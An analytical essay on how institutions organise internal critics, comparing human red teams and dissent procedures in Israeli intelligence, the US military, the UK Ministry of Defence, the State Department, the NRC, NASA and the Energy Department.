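The Control Department can search the intelligence that the Research Division uses. When it writes a "shadow" paper, which gives its real opinion, its staff try to know the material almost as well as the responsible analysts do. But some of what they need is not in any database. An analyst may explain in a meeting why a source seems unreliable and never write it down. If the department is excluded from such meetings because its papers are harsh, it has to rely on corridor conversations and former officials, and its criticism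 may be weaker because it doesn't know what the analysts have already said or done.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel reviewing a differing professional opinion can read documents and interview staff. The interviews matter because an engineer may remember a calculation or a doubt that is not in the final report.

Secrecy rules can shut a critic out altogether. In early 1961 Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, heard about the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. He asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to let the bureau's Cuba specialists study it. Rusk refused because the plan was too closely held. The invasion that April failed within days. Its planners had hoped it would encourage Cubans to rise against Fidel Castro, and Hilsman's specialists were well qualified to judge how likely that was.

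Rusk had reason to limit readers, since each one made a leak more likely. But a few specialists would have added little risk, especially since newspapers had already reported on the exiles' training. A permanent office has an advantage because its staff can get security clearances long before a particular plan needs examining.

### The Hamas attack plan

More than a year before October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan, known as "Jericho Wall", for a large attack on southern Israel. Officials considered the plan aspirational. There is no public evidence that the Control Department saw it before Hamas attacked, or that anyone withheld it.

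The department's warnings of September 2023 are only weak evidence of whether its head knew about the plan. Nothing in the published passages resembles the plan, so he may not have known. But he may have known and thought it unimportant, or mentioned it in passages that remain secret.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, the part of Aman that intercepts communications, was also warning about the plan at about the same time. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email that the sergeant, identified only as "V", sent to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October. V wrote that Hamas had trained forces to carry out the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

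Israeli leaders believed that Hamas was deterred and that it lacked the ability to launch a large attack. The head of the Control Department was challenging the first belief, and V had evidence against the second. Someone who had both could have made a much stronger case than either of them did. Hanauer and Connell report that intelligence often circulated informally, which limited how much of it reached other agencies and senior officials. Better access might have helped the department in 2023, although leaders who had rejected the two arguments separately might also have rejected them together.

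### The review of the bin Laden compound

In 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had identified him there. Shortly before President Barack Obama decided whether to order a raid, the National Counterterrorism Center formed an ad hoc red team of a few analysts who had not worked on the search. The United States let them examine the intelligence, even though the case was one of its most closely guarded. The analysts considered other explanations, such as the compound belonging to a different al-Qaeda figure.

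The reviewers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there went as low as 40 percent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at about 60 percent, and the agency's lead analyst on the case put it at 90 percent or more.

Morell told Obama that the estimates differed because people had different experiences, and that nobody had better information. He had lived through the CIA's mistake about Iraq's weapons, and he thought the circumstantial evidence for those weapons had been stronger than the evidence for bin Laden's presence. The reviewers had seen the intelligence, so supporters of the higher estimates couldn't dismiss the 40 percent estimate as a guess by people who didn't know the case.

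The lowest estimate, 40 percent, could have been reasonable even though bin Laden was in the compound, since things with a 40 percent chance happen often. The review gave Obama a cautious figure from people with no stake in the search, and he could decide whether a raid would be worth the risk even at those odds. Officials chose to ask for the review, but no rule required one, and another president might have heard only from the people who had spent years on the search.

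### Shryock's case against reading everything

Richard Shryock, whose staff wrote the 1974 study of devil's advocacy for the US intelligence agencies, thought a critic could read too much. He had led several reviews of intelligence failures, including the failure to foresee the October 1973 war. In a memo ten days after the study, he named three occupational hazards for analysts: preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus, and what he called the current intelligence syndrome.

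Shryock wanted a challenger who lacks the analysts' preconceptions, feels no pressure from their consensus, and "does not read every scrap of current intelligence". Such a person would know less than the analysts, but he argued that the challenge would be valuable mainly for its different perspective. He saw its purpose as alerting analysts to something they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, more than sending policymakers a rival opinion.

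The 1973 reports show how daily reading could create the problem. On 3 October the CIA passed on a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. The next day's warning report described Egypt's activity as an exercise. On 6 October, the day the war began, the CIA wrote in its daily bulletin that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. Each new movement had an innocent explanation that fitted the previous day's judgment. Someone who read all the reports together might have found it strange that military activity by two of Israel's neighbours needed innocent explanations in the same week.

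The discovery of Syria's reactor partly supports Shryock. According to Even and colleagues, a major proposed in January 2006 that Syria might be building one. He had developed the idea while he was away on a course and not following the daily material, by trying to work out why the facts he knew didn't fit together. For example, a suspicious site was on the bank of the Euphrates, where a reactor could get cooling water. He recommended searching images of the area for unusual buildings near the river, and that July Aman's imagery analysts picked out the right one.

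But he was a specialist in the subject, and a newcomer might not have noticed anything odd about the site. The Control Department had the distance Shryock wanted but still underestimated Syria's progress, largely because few people seemed to be involved. The historians conclude that a small office covering many subjects struggles to become expert enough in any of them.

Shryock's argument is therefore a good reason to keep critics away from the daily flow of reports, but not to deny them the right to look things up. Kashi, for example, found the missile reports without reading naval intelligence every morning.

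### Forming a view before reading the official one

An institution can try to get both benefits by controlling the order in which a critic reads:

1. The critic receives the question and basic background, but not the official assessment, and writes down what evidence each possible answer should have produced.
2. The critic searches the collected material for that evidence and records a provisional answer, with a level of confidence.
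3. The critic reads the official assessment and its sources, questions the authors, and explains any change of mind.

The written record would help readers judge the result. Learning that a source was a fabricator is a good reason for a critic to lower an estimate from 60 percent to 20 percent. If the critic can say only that the experts seem sure, the leader knows not to treat the critic's agreement as a second opinion.

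Staged access would suit the Control Department's shadow papers. The historians say that a decision-maker can be more confident when the department and the Research Division reach the same conclusion, but that is true only if the department did not start from the division's answer. Staged access would not suit a formal counter-paper, because its writer has to start from the prevailing view.

Staged access has problems. A critic who works in the same building probably knows the official view already, and the collected reports may carry titles and comments by people who share it. Critics can become attached to their first answers. The procedure also takes time, so it suits long-term forecasts better than urgent warnings. Bringing in one or two people from another subject for the first two steps would reduce some of these problems, provided that an expert checks their work afterwards.

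### More than a few critics can read

A right to see all the evidence is less useful when there is too much for anyone to read. The last chapter of the historians' book cites measurements from 2010 at one Israeli collection organization, where staff had processed fewer than 1 percent of the items in its databases and passed fewer than 1 percent of the processed items to research analysts. So fewer than one item in 10,000 reached an analyst, and the analysts said that only a few percent of what they received added anything significant.

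The Research Division's own analysts had therefore never seen most of what the organization had collected. The much smaller Control Department couldn't read the rest, however hard it worked. Its staff would do better to look for particular signs, as Kashi did. They could also ask analysts for the reports they had considered and rejected, which are far fewer, and read a random sample of the items nobody had opened.

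The chapter recommends using software to search the whole mass for unusual patterns, one of the uses people now propose for AI critics. It also warns that software can introduce errors that a critic won't find by reading the finished assessment. Suppose an intelligence agency trains a program to predict who will carry out an attack, using records of people detained for terrorism. The program may learn that an arrest is a strong sign of a coming attack, although in many of those cases the attack came first and led to the arrest. To catch that mistake, a critic needs to see the training records and know how the analysts turned their question into something a computer could measure. The chapter therefore advises the department to join the work much earlier, while analysts are still choosing their data.

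## Rotating and permanent staff in red teams

Critics can use evidence only if they understand it and are willing to report what they find. Permanent critics improve with practice, remember which past warnings were false alarms, and don't have to worry about their next posting. But they can lose touch with how the institution works now, and colleagues learn to predict what they will say. Rotating critics arrive with recent knowledge and can take the habit of criticism back to their old jobs, but they may soon be working for the people they criticize.

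The choice is less simple than it looks, because an institution can set three things separately:

- The length of a tour affects how much critics can learn and how stale they become.
- Their origin affects how well they know the institution and how many of its assumptions they share.
- Control of their next assignment determines whose displeasure they have reason to fear.

Five Marine officers joined the red team at US Army headquarters in 2008 under a two-year agreement. Brendan Mulvaney, who led the Marines there from 2009, describes the arrangement in *Don't box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012). The Marines served short tours, but they came from outside the Army, and the Marine Corps chose their next jobs. An Army officer on the same team for the same two years might have gone on to work for a general whose plans the team had criticized.

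### Short tours at the CIA and long ones in Rome

The CIA Red Cell had 12 or 13 members in 2016. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that they stayed for two years on average and then returned to their normal jobs. At that rate, the unit was replacing about six people a year. He approves of this because he thinks many people should learn the methods but "nobody should red team forever".

Rotating staff could find it awkward to return to their old offices. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the Red Cell, explains why such units quickly become unpopular. An expert who has studied a subject for 20 years may find that the Red Cell has presented senior officials with a possibility the expert ruled out long ago, without consulting the expert first.

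Red Cell members usually worked on subjects outside their specialty, which probably reduced the problem. A China analyst would mostly have annoyed people in other offices. But the China office also got less criticism from people who knew its habits well. Many senior analysts applied whenever a place opened, so they presumably didn't expect a tour to ruin their careers. That could change under another director. Henshaw says that the rest of the organization will try to neuter such a unit if it has no leader to defend it, and that this has happened at the CIA.

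Prospero Lambertini, by contrast, spent four years as deputy and then 16 as Promoter of the Faith, which gave him time to master a very technical procedure. He also had little to fear from the candidates' supporters, because the pope controlled his career. The pope had to judge each case, so he had reason to want someone capable arguing against the candidate. Lambertini's independence may therefore have owed more to who controlled his next job than to his long tenure. He was an unusually distinguished holder of the office, though, so his career may not be typical.

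Civilian staffing at Israel's Control Department could have a similar effect, since civilians aren't competing for the next military rank. But they still depend on the head of Aman. INSS reports the change to civilian staff without explaining the reasons for it or its effect on the department's criticism.

### The Army's school for critics

The US Army tried to combine short tours with lasting skill by training its critics at a permanent school. It opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly. A Pentagon team had concluded that the military's failure to challenge its own assumptions was partly to blame. The U.S. Army (2014) dates the founding to 2006, perhaps because the first course for red team leaders ended that May (Richmeier, *Army pilot program graduates students*, 2006).

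According to the school's *What we do and how*, the four parts of the curriculum were critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-reflection and ways to reduce groupthink. Courses lasted two to 16 weeks. Bryce Hoffman, a business writer who attended in 2015, describes his class in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). His classmates were 11 Army officers and one Air Force intelligence officer, and their instructor had planned the invasion of Iraq. The class read dozens of books and practised techniques such as the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why.

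The school's founders had hoped to change how all officers thought, but they settled for training specialists. Graduates received a code on their personnel records, and the Army could reserve jobs for people who had it. In September 2024, three years after the school closed, a search of Army records found 235 such positions, according to *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026).

The Army withdrew the school's $2.5 million in funding from 1 October 2021. The school's director said only that the money would go to other priorities. *Shuttering Asymmetric Warfare Group and Red Team is the wrong direction* (Army Times, 2020) attributes the closure to the Army's shift from fighting insurgents to preparing for large-scale war. Cost alone seems an unlikely reason, since Coffee or Die reported that the Pentagon awarded a $20 million-a-year contract for hypersonic weapons research around the time the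 closure became public. Hoffman blames the Trump administration's dislike of criticism and its diversion of defence money to a border wall, but he runs a company that sells red team training.

Some of the school's defenders concede that its methods didn't suit every unit. In The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, Garri Hendell points out that units at home spend most of their time on training tasks with clearly defined goals, which leave a red team little to question. In *On Red Team's Closure*, an anonymous graduate, logos52, goes further and calls the closure fully justified. The graduate still values the principles but thinks the exercises took too long and were designed as if busy leaders could work like a permanent think tank.

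A rotating team that relies on a school to train its members is fragile. If members stay for two years, about half leave each year, so the team can lose its skill soon after the training stops, even if nobody decides to abolish it. Hendell reports that the Army eventually also removed the designated red team positions from its divisions, in September 2025.

### Marines on commanders' staffs

In November 2010, General James Amos, the commandant of the Marine Corps, ordered the Corps to make red teams a regular practice. When the Army closed its headquarters red team in 2011, he made the Marines who had served on it his own red team. Zenko says many senior officers resisted the wider plan because they didn't want to give up staff positions or send people away for training.

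The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Red Team Policy* (2017) required every expeditionary force and brigade to have a red team. Members reported to the chief of staff but had the right to go directly to the commanding general. They had to complete a six- or nine-week course at Fort Leavenworth before starting the job or within 90 days of starting. The Marines had about 25 places a year on the course.

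The Corps' training command managed red team assignments, which gave the local general less control over who joined. But the policy did not specify who would write the members' performance reports. If the chief of staff wrote them, the members' career prospects depended on the person who helped the general run the headquarters.

Zenko's interviews suggest that a right of access did not guarantee attention. At another Council on Foreign Relations event, he quoted a Marine who compared his red team to children at the kids' table, in a separate room in a separate building. A Marine lieutenant colonel told Zenko that a rising officer earns more praise for reading the boss's mind than for thinking critically. Being close to the boss can also be a problem. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a small group that did some red teaming but spent most of its time on his daily requests.

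The Marine programme also seems to have faded. Hoffman wrote in 2020 that the Corps had closed its own red team school at Quantico, Virginia, a couple of years earlier. CIMSEC's *Intel Owns Red* refers to the commandant's team in the past tense. Yet Oren counts 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marines' planning manual, compared with ten in the Army's, so how often an institution's manuals mention red teaming is a poor guide to how many critics it still has.

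### What the teams achieved

Much of the case for military red teams comes from people who served on them or trained for them. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls serving in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, which plans operations in the Middle East. The command assumed in its plans that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after international troops left, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team disputed both. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

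Planners acknowledged the team's arguments but struggled to include them in the plans. They needed an explicit order to write a formal alternative plan, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to the decision-maker. Gerber is describing her own team's work more than a decade later, but if she is right, the critics had enough skill and independence to question the plans, and better staffing would probably not have helped much.

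Oren recommends putting trained red team members in units as small as a battalion, about 600 soldiers. He bases this on doctrine, interviews and historical examples, and does not compare the results of units with and without red teams. In one interview, a retired general credits expert red team analysis with helping a US division overthrow Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler. But the American forces were so much stronger than Panama's that they would probably have won without it.

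Gerber wants the Defense Department to study which arrangements work best under which conditions. She expects permanent teams to suit commands that constantly revise plans for high-stakes conflicts, while outside reviewers could serve commands that plan less often. She also reports that many commands disbanded the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning but kept groups that play the enemy, whose criticism is easier to accept.

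### British red teams formed for one project

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends that a red team ideally be formed for a particular project, rather than kept as a standing team that handles many tasks. It recommends six members, because a team of fewer than four lacks variety and one of more than eight is hard to run. The team should include experts on the subject and intelligent people who know nothing about the subject.

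Members of such a team have no time to become predictable, and the mixture of experts and newcomers is sensible. But they have little time to learn from earlier reviews, and they may return within weeks to an officer whose plan they criticized. The handbook warns that an unscrupulous customer may use a red team for "hatchet jobs". Its chapter on red teams does not cover who should assess the members or choose their next posts.

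Most of the handbook covers quick techniques that anyone can use without a separate red team. Earlier editions concentrated on formal red teams, but this one argues that staff often lack the time and money for them. In one technique, everyone at a meeting speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. These habits require almost no time or money and can improve decisions that no red team would review. However, people are still judging their own plans, which Zenko compares to grading your own homework.

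The ministry also has a permanent office that challenges its plans and advises the defence secretary. According to the UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the office had a core of about 25 people, who brought in other experts as needed. It had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, though that count does not measure how many plans changed. The permanent staff can remember what earlier exercises found, and the temporary experts bring current knowledge. Because the core staff work for a minister, they should be less dependent on any general whose plans they examine.

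### A critic facing a promotion board

A red team member's next assignment can affect their criticism. For example, a major 14 months into a two-year tour with a headquarters red team might notice that a general's plan relies on a foreign port whose government has not agreed to its use. Eight months later, that general would sit on the major's promotion board.

The major could write that the plan will fail without the port, or that access to the port "merits monitoring". Suppose the major believes that the blunt version has a 5 percent chance of changing the plan but would cut the major's chance of promotion from 70 to 60 percent. The blunt version is clearly better for the soldiers who would have to carry out the plan, but worse for the major's career.

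The general may be perfectly fair and even admire the blunt paper. But the major has to choose the wording before finding out, so the fear can soften the criticism even if no reprisal would have followed. The loss is also hard to detect, because the cautious paper looks like ordinary staff work. Several staffing rules could reduce the conflict:

| Rule | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
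| The general does not vote on the major's promotion | The general's direct power over the result | The board loses the opinion of someone who knows the major's work |
| Someone outside the headquarters writes the major's performance report | The general's influence over the major's file | The writer sees less of the major's daily work |
| The Army fixes the major's next post before the tour begins | Fear of a bad posting | The post may no longer suit the major or the Army, and promotion is still uncertain |
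| The team takes only recently promoted officers | A promotion decision during the tour | Fewer candidates, and later boards will still read the reports |
| The team borrows an officer from another service | The general's control over the officer's career | The officer knows less about the plan, and the home service may not value the tour |
| The team uses permanent civilians or officers about to retire | Most of the fear about military promotion | Their knowledge ages, and few of them take the habit of criticism back to a planning job |

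Keeping the general off the board is easy, but it isn't enough if the general or a close subordinate writes the major's performance report. Having an outsider write the report would probably help more. The outsider should still ask the general whether the major's facts were right, since a red team also needs protection from careless members.

Using officers who are about to retire removes more of the conflict. Zenko says that good red teamers are often "old enough that they don't care anymore", or too young to know better. But a team made up only of officers near retirement may look like a place for people nobody else wanted, which would make it easier for generals to ignore.

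A mixed team could avoid some of these problems. A permanent civilian leader would sign the papers and present them to the general. Officers on two-year tours would supply recent knowledge, and someone outside the headquarters would assess their work. With only six people on the team, the general might still guess who had asked about the port. The arrangement would also depend heavily on the leader, who could soften every paper the officers wrote.

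## The duty to answer a written dissent

At US Central Command, no rule required planners to show the red team's alternatives to the officer making the decision. Several US agencies do have written rules on how officials must respond to an employee who disagrees in writing. The required response ranges from a brief acknowledgement to a formal investigation.

Suppose an engineer at a safety agency argues in a memo that power plants should inspect a certain valve every two years, while the agency requires an inspection every five. The memo cites two valves that failed in their third year. The agency could have any of five duties:

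| Duty | What the engineer gets |
|---|---|
| To acknowledge | A note confirming that the memo arrived |
| To reply | A letter stating that the agency requires an inspection every five years |
| To reply on the merits | A letter arguing that the two failures don't justify a change, because both valves were of an older design |
| To investigate | A report by people with no stake in the rule, who check whether the valves really were of an older design |
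| To decide, with a right of appeal | A written decision to keep or change the rule, which the engineer can ask a more senior official to review |

A dissent channel is a reporting mechanism if it requires only a reply on the merits, and a resolution mechanism if it requires at least an investigation. An official can write a good reply just by explaining what the agency already believes. An investigation obliges someone to find out whether the engineer is right, and a decision makes a particular official responsible for the answer. POGO considers a reporting mechanism successful when leaders learn of a dissent and can take it into account, a standard that a channel could meet every year without changing any policy.

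### The Dissent Channel's rules

William Rogers, Richard Nixon's first secretary of state, wanted to hear well-argued dissent that would not otherwise reach him, according to the Congressional Research Service. A duty to listen was enough for that, but an early dissent raised the question of whether the department also had to act on what it heard. In 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in East Pakistan, and 20 of his staff urged the administration to intervene against what they called "selective genocide" there. They also predicted that a new nation would emerge, as Bangladesh soon did. The administration had certainly received the message, because it pressed Rogers to recall Blood to Washington, but it kept its policy because Nixon valued his friendship with Pakistan's president and had his own plans for China.

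The State Department's 1998 rules still did not require anyone to investigate a dissent or decide who was right. The writer had to be a US citizen employed by the department or a related agency such as USAID, so contractors, retired diplomats and foreign staff could not use the channel. The message had to concern a substantive question of foreign policy that the writer could not raise fully and in time through ordinary reporting. Nobody had to approve its contents. An ambassador who received a dissent had to forward it promptly, and forwarding it did not imply agreement.

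The Policy Planning Staff could reject a message that didn't meet these conditions. Otherwise it immediately gave copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary and a few other senior officials. It had to acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a "substantive reply" within 30 to 60 working days. Sixty working days is 12 weeks, which is slow if the dissent concerns a war.

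The word "substantive" suggests a duty to reply on the merits, but the rules did little to enforce it. The Policy Planning Staff, which drafted the reply, worked for the secretary, whose policy the dissenter was probably criticizing. The chair of the Open Forum, an office created in 1967 to bring the secretary alternative ideas, had to clear each reply, mainly to check that it complied with the regulations. A dissenter who received an evasive reply had no right to appeal.

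### What dissenters at State received

POGO found that dissenters often get a reply that does not engage with their argument. One dissenter called the answer to his 1975 cable "mealy-mouthed", and several former employees said that more recent replies might simply restate the administration's position. Elzar Camper, a diplomatic security specialist, used the dissent channel in 2017 to recommend that his bureau have more power to vet visa applicants. Department leaders expressed some appreciation but, by his account, did not address his main concerns. His own bureau's leaders were more interested and used some of his recommendations as talking points with National Security Council officials.

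David Holmes had more success in early 2013. He wrote that the department's confusing, overlapping lines of authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan "hindered our diplomatic effectiveness". The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, gave him an award and credited his message with prompting leaders to reassess their approach. A press report later said that the Obama administration planned to dismantle the special office he had criticized, and the Trump administration closed it.

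The evidence that Holmes caused this is weak, because it comes largely from the organization that gave him the award, and the department may have had other reasons to close the office. His subject probably helped too, since a secretary of state can reorganize the department much more easily than end a war. AFSA's president told POGO that Holmes's message was so good that it went all the way to the secretary. Under the 1998 rules every message should go to the secretary, so his remark suggests that most get little attention there.

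The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2017 that the few publicly known dissent messages had rarely affected policy. Dissents over Iraq in 2003 and 2004, Syria in 2016 and the travel ban in 2017 apparently changed nothing. The one exception it gave was a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to prompt the Dayton peace accords, although the accords came three years later, under a different president.

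A good reply and a change of policy don't always go together. John Kerry, then secretary of state, met in person with several people who wrote the Syria message and discussed their concerns, more than the rules required, but the policy continued. José Garzón had the opposite experience at USAID, whose dissent channel promised a substantive response within 30 days. He complained in 2013 that the agency employed too few Hispanic people, and felt that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". Yet Donald Steinberg, then the deputy administrator, told POGO that the agency changed its hiring standards in response. It had been rejecting applicants without a master's degree to keep the number of applicants manageable, and found that this excluded a disproportionate share of minority candidates.

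The rules may have changed since January 2025. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) lists changes to the Foreign Affairs Manual, which contains the channel's rules, among the upheavals at the department. Some diplomats told AFSA that their reports from abroad had to reflect Washington's political views. That should make a separate channel more valuable, but the staff who answer its messages work for the same leadership. An acknowledgement gives a dissenter little protection because it is private and leaders may still publicly deny that the message exists, as they did with the 2025 cable on USAID.

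### A panel, an agreed summary and a decision

The NRC (2023) described a much more demanding procedure in its directive on differing professional opinions, which applied until the agency began changing the process in 2025. The time limits were goals, counted in business days:

1. The employee submitted a statement explaining the agency's position, the objection, its importance for safety, what might happen if the agency ignored it, and possible alternatives. The employee could also name experts to sit on a review panel.
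2. The program's manager had 10 days to decide whether the dissent qualified, and could spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
3. Officials had 10 days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's list. Members could not have authority over the employee, and as far as possible they could not have helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel wrote a short summary of the issues and asked the employee to agree to it.
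5. The panel investigated and sent a report to the decision-maker within 75 days of its appointment.
6. The head of the office or region that had issued the disputed document, or a deputy, decided within 30 days and gave reasons in writing.
7. The employee then had 15 days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations. The goal for deciding an appeal was 77 days.

The agreed summary prevents officials from answering an easier question than the one the dissenter asked, which is a common evasion. If the valve engineer has agreed that the issue is whether newer valves also fail in their third year, a report on how well plants keep their inspection records wouldn't count as an answer. But the summary also binds the dissenter. An engineer who discovered a worse problem halfway through would need special approval to add it or have to start a new case.

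Letting the dissenter nominate a member makes it harder for managers to fill the panel with people who already agree with them. The panel also had to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives, so it could not dismiss an argument because the dissenter was seen as troublesome.

The decision was the weakest step, because the person who made it usually ran the office that had produced the disputed position and could reject the panel's conclusions. However, the decision had to be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the reasons for it. On appeal, that reader might be the executive director, so an office head who overruled a critical report had to expect questions.

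The procedure was also slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, according to POGO, compared with the agency's earlier goal of 120. Dissenters may have minded less than managers did, since most of those who answered a 2013 survey considered their panel's review timely. But the disputed position was already in effect, so if the dissenter was right, the agency was relying on a mistake for most of a year.

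Employees use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft before anyone has defended its position in public or based other decisions on it, so the position should be easier to change. Under the 2023 rules, employees whose objections did not change the draft could raise the same concern as a differing professional opinion once the agency had issued the document.

### Shorter reviews and no appeals

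In 2018 an internal report recommended 20 changes to the two processes, many of them meant to reduce the burden on managers. One allowed decision-makers to use a smaller panel, or none, if they thought a case didn't need a more extensive review. The NRC planned to finish nearly all the changes by the end of 2020. In 2024 Congress told the agency to keep a dissent's effect on its decisions and schedules in proportion to the issue's importance for safety.

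In its July 2025 report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, the NRC announced much larger changes. The agency would resolve objections to drafts within 20 days and differing professional opinions within 30. Staff would use an analysis tool to rate each issue's significance as low, medium or high. They would pass the most serious issues to other procedures, such as one for urgent risks, and review the medium ones further. They would document the low-rated issues and close them without further action.

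When an issue has a low rating, the agency records the dissent but doesn't have to investigate it, so the mechanism goes back to reporting dissent instead of resolving it. That is reasonable if everyone agrees the issue is minor, but the dissenter may be arguing that the agency has underestimated a danger. If the tool relies on the agency's own risk estimates, the engineer's memo could get a low rating because of the very assumption it disputes.

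Reformers had good reason to want a lighter process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop at which participants described cases that lasted years and took people away from more important safety work. They also said some dissenters didn't expect to overturn anything and only wanted the agency to record their view. But one former branch chief thought many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without the process. If dissenters could choose to have their view recorded without an investigation, the agency would avoid some unnecessary reviews but wouldn't gain the power to decide whose objection to skip.

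The 2025 plan also abolished appeals. Employees had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions. The NRC told Congress that only one appeal had changed the outcome, and it concluded that appeals were not worth the resources they used.

A success rate of 4 percent could mean that the original decisions were sound, or that senior officials seldom overruled their office heads. The figure may also understate what appeals achieved. In the 2019 dispute over reactor fuel, the agency promised several changes to its processes only after the employee appealed. Either that was the one successful appeal, or the agency counted it as a failure. The possibility of an appeal may also improve decisions that nobody appeals, because an office head who expects a review has a reason to be careful. Without appeals, the head of the office that took the disputed position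 may make the final decision.

Since March 2026, the agency's goals have been even shorter, at 11 to 21 days. Its two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, compared with a historical average of 59 days for objections to drafts. Nuclear News reports that staff assigned to a dissent will now work only on that, instead of fitting it around their normal duties.

This may account for much of the time saved. A panel member who spent one day in five on a case during the old 75-day period would have worked on it for 15 full days, which fits within the new limit. But some steps depend on other people. Under the 2023 rules, a dissenter could take 10 days to comment on the summary of issues, about half the maximum time now planned for the whole case.

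### Agreed facts at NASA, and approval to disagree at Energy

Under the process NASA created after losing the shuttle Columbia, the two sides of a disagreement write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, then each side's position, reasons and recommendations. The responsible manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal up the chain of command as far as the head of NASA. In urgent cases, the manager can hear both sides in person without a written document.

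A joint statement shows the manager where the two sides agree and where they differ. If both accept that a seal leaked in three of 40 tests and differ only over whether that is safe enough, they don't need to argue about the number of leaks in the meeting. But this process has no independent panel to look for facts that neither side has, and a junior engineer may find it hard to negotiate the wording with a program's leaders.

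NASA's process also gives the dissenter an unusual advantage, because the disputed decision usually waits until the dissent is resolved. A manager can still go ahead, but has to acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. According to POGO, the process has no fixed deadline, and two cases took between four and seven months. At the State Department, the policy continues during a delay, which mainly hurts the dissenter. A delay at NASA also inconveniences the people who want to proceed, so they have a reason to settle the dispute.

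The Energy Department created its process in 2005 and based it partly on the NRC's, but limited it to technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. If the decision-maker wants to depart from the panel's recommendations, a senior department official has to approve. This is a stronger check than the NRC's requirement to give reasons, because someone outside the dispute must agree before the decision-maker can overrule the panel.

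The department especially needs that check because contractors run its national laboratories. When POGO reviewed the process in 2020, the department had over 95,000 contractor workers and 14,000 government employees. The department could choose one of a contractor's own senior managers to decide a dissent about that contractor's work. But the approval rule protects the panel more than it protects the dissenter. A manager who finds the dissenter convincing also needs permission to disagree with a panel that wrongly sided with management, and in some cases that panel is a single person.

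| Procedure | Who examines the dispute | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel, 1998 rules | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | No |
| NRC differing professional opinion, 2023 rules | A panel, normally of three | Head of the office or region that issued the document, or a deputy | Yes for employees, no for contractors |
| NASA dissenting opinion | The two sides together | The responsible manager | Yes, up to the head of NASA |
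| Energy Department | A panel, sometimes of one | A manager, who needs approval to depart from the panel | Yes, including for contractors |

None of these decisions guarantees that anyone will fix the problem. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, managers were to set completion dates for any follow-up work and explain delays to the dissenter. NASA's separate safety reporting system keeps a case open until all corrective work is done, which can take 9 to 18 months for a non-critical issue.

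### Whether a reply prevents ritual

The Dissent Channel shows that officials often answer objections without thinking about them, although supporters of a duty to reply argue that having to answer forces them to. An official can restate the policy without considering whether it is right, and the same letter could answer a strong message or a weak one. The local promoters' standard letters to Rome had the same fault. A duty to reply prevents silence, but objections can still become a ritual if they all receive the same kind of answer.

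A duty to reply on the merits is better, but only if someone besides the dissenter will read the reply and can reject it. In a canonization case, the cardinals saw both the promoter's objections and the advocate's answers before they advised the pope. The NRC's executive director received the panel's report, the decision and the appeal together. But a diplomat who gets an evasive letter may be the only person who notices the evasion and cares, and can do little except write again.

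The duty also needs a penalty for ignoring it. Aman's Research Division left the 2010 counter-paper on Egypt unanswered despite the rule requiring a response, and the division's forecast stood. Under a rule like NASA's, the forecast would have waited until the division replied or a senior officer took responsibility for issuing it without a reply. Delay could be dangerous for an urgent warning, so the officer would need the power to release it at once. But the officer's name would be on the decision, and anyone reviewing the forecast later could ask why the objection went unanswered.

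The NRC's record is more encouraging. POGO found that the agency's dissent processes fairly often led it to clarify or change policies. The stronger duties probably contributed, but it may also have helped that most NRC disputes are technical.

### Disputes that evidence can't settle

POGO notes that resolution mechanisms exist mostly in agencies where the disagreements are technical. Engineers can test a valve, and a panel of experts can often say which side the results support. Whether to withdraw from a war also depends on how much risk and suffering people will accept for an uncertain gain. A panel of officials has no special authority to decide that, and voters can't hold it responsible for the choice as they can a president.

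The division is less clear in practice. The NRC's 2023 process accepted legal, policy and administrative disputes, and NASA's covers any substantive disagreement over whether a decision is in the agency's best interests. Technical disputes also involve judgments about acceptable risk. A former NRC commissioner told the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's workshop, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder". Two engineers can agree that a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and still disagree about whether to replace it.

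But many foreign policy dissents contain claims that someone could check. Holmes said that two parts of the department had overlapping responsibilities, and a panel could have compared their duties and interviewed the embassies that dealt with both. The panel could not have decided how important Afghanistan should be to the United States, but it could have checked Holmes's claim without deciding that.

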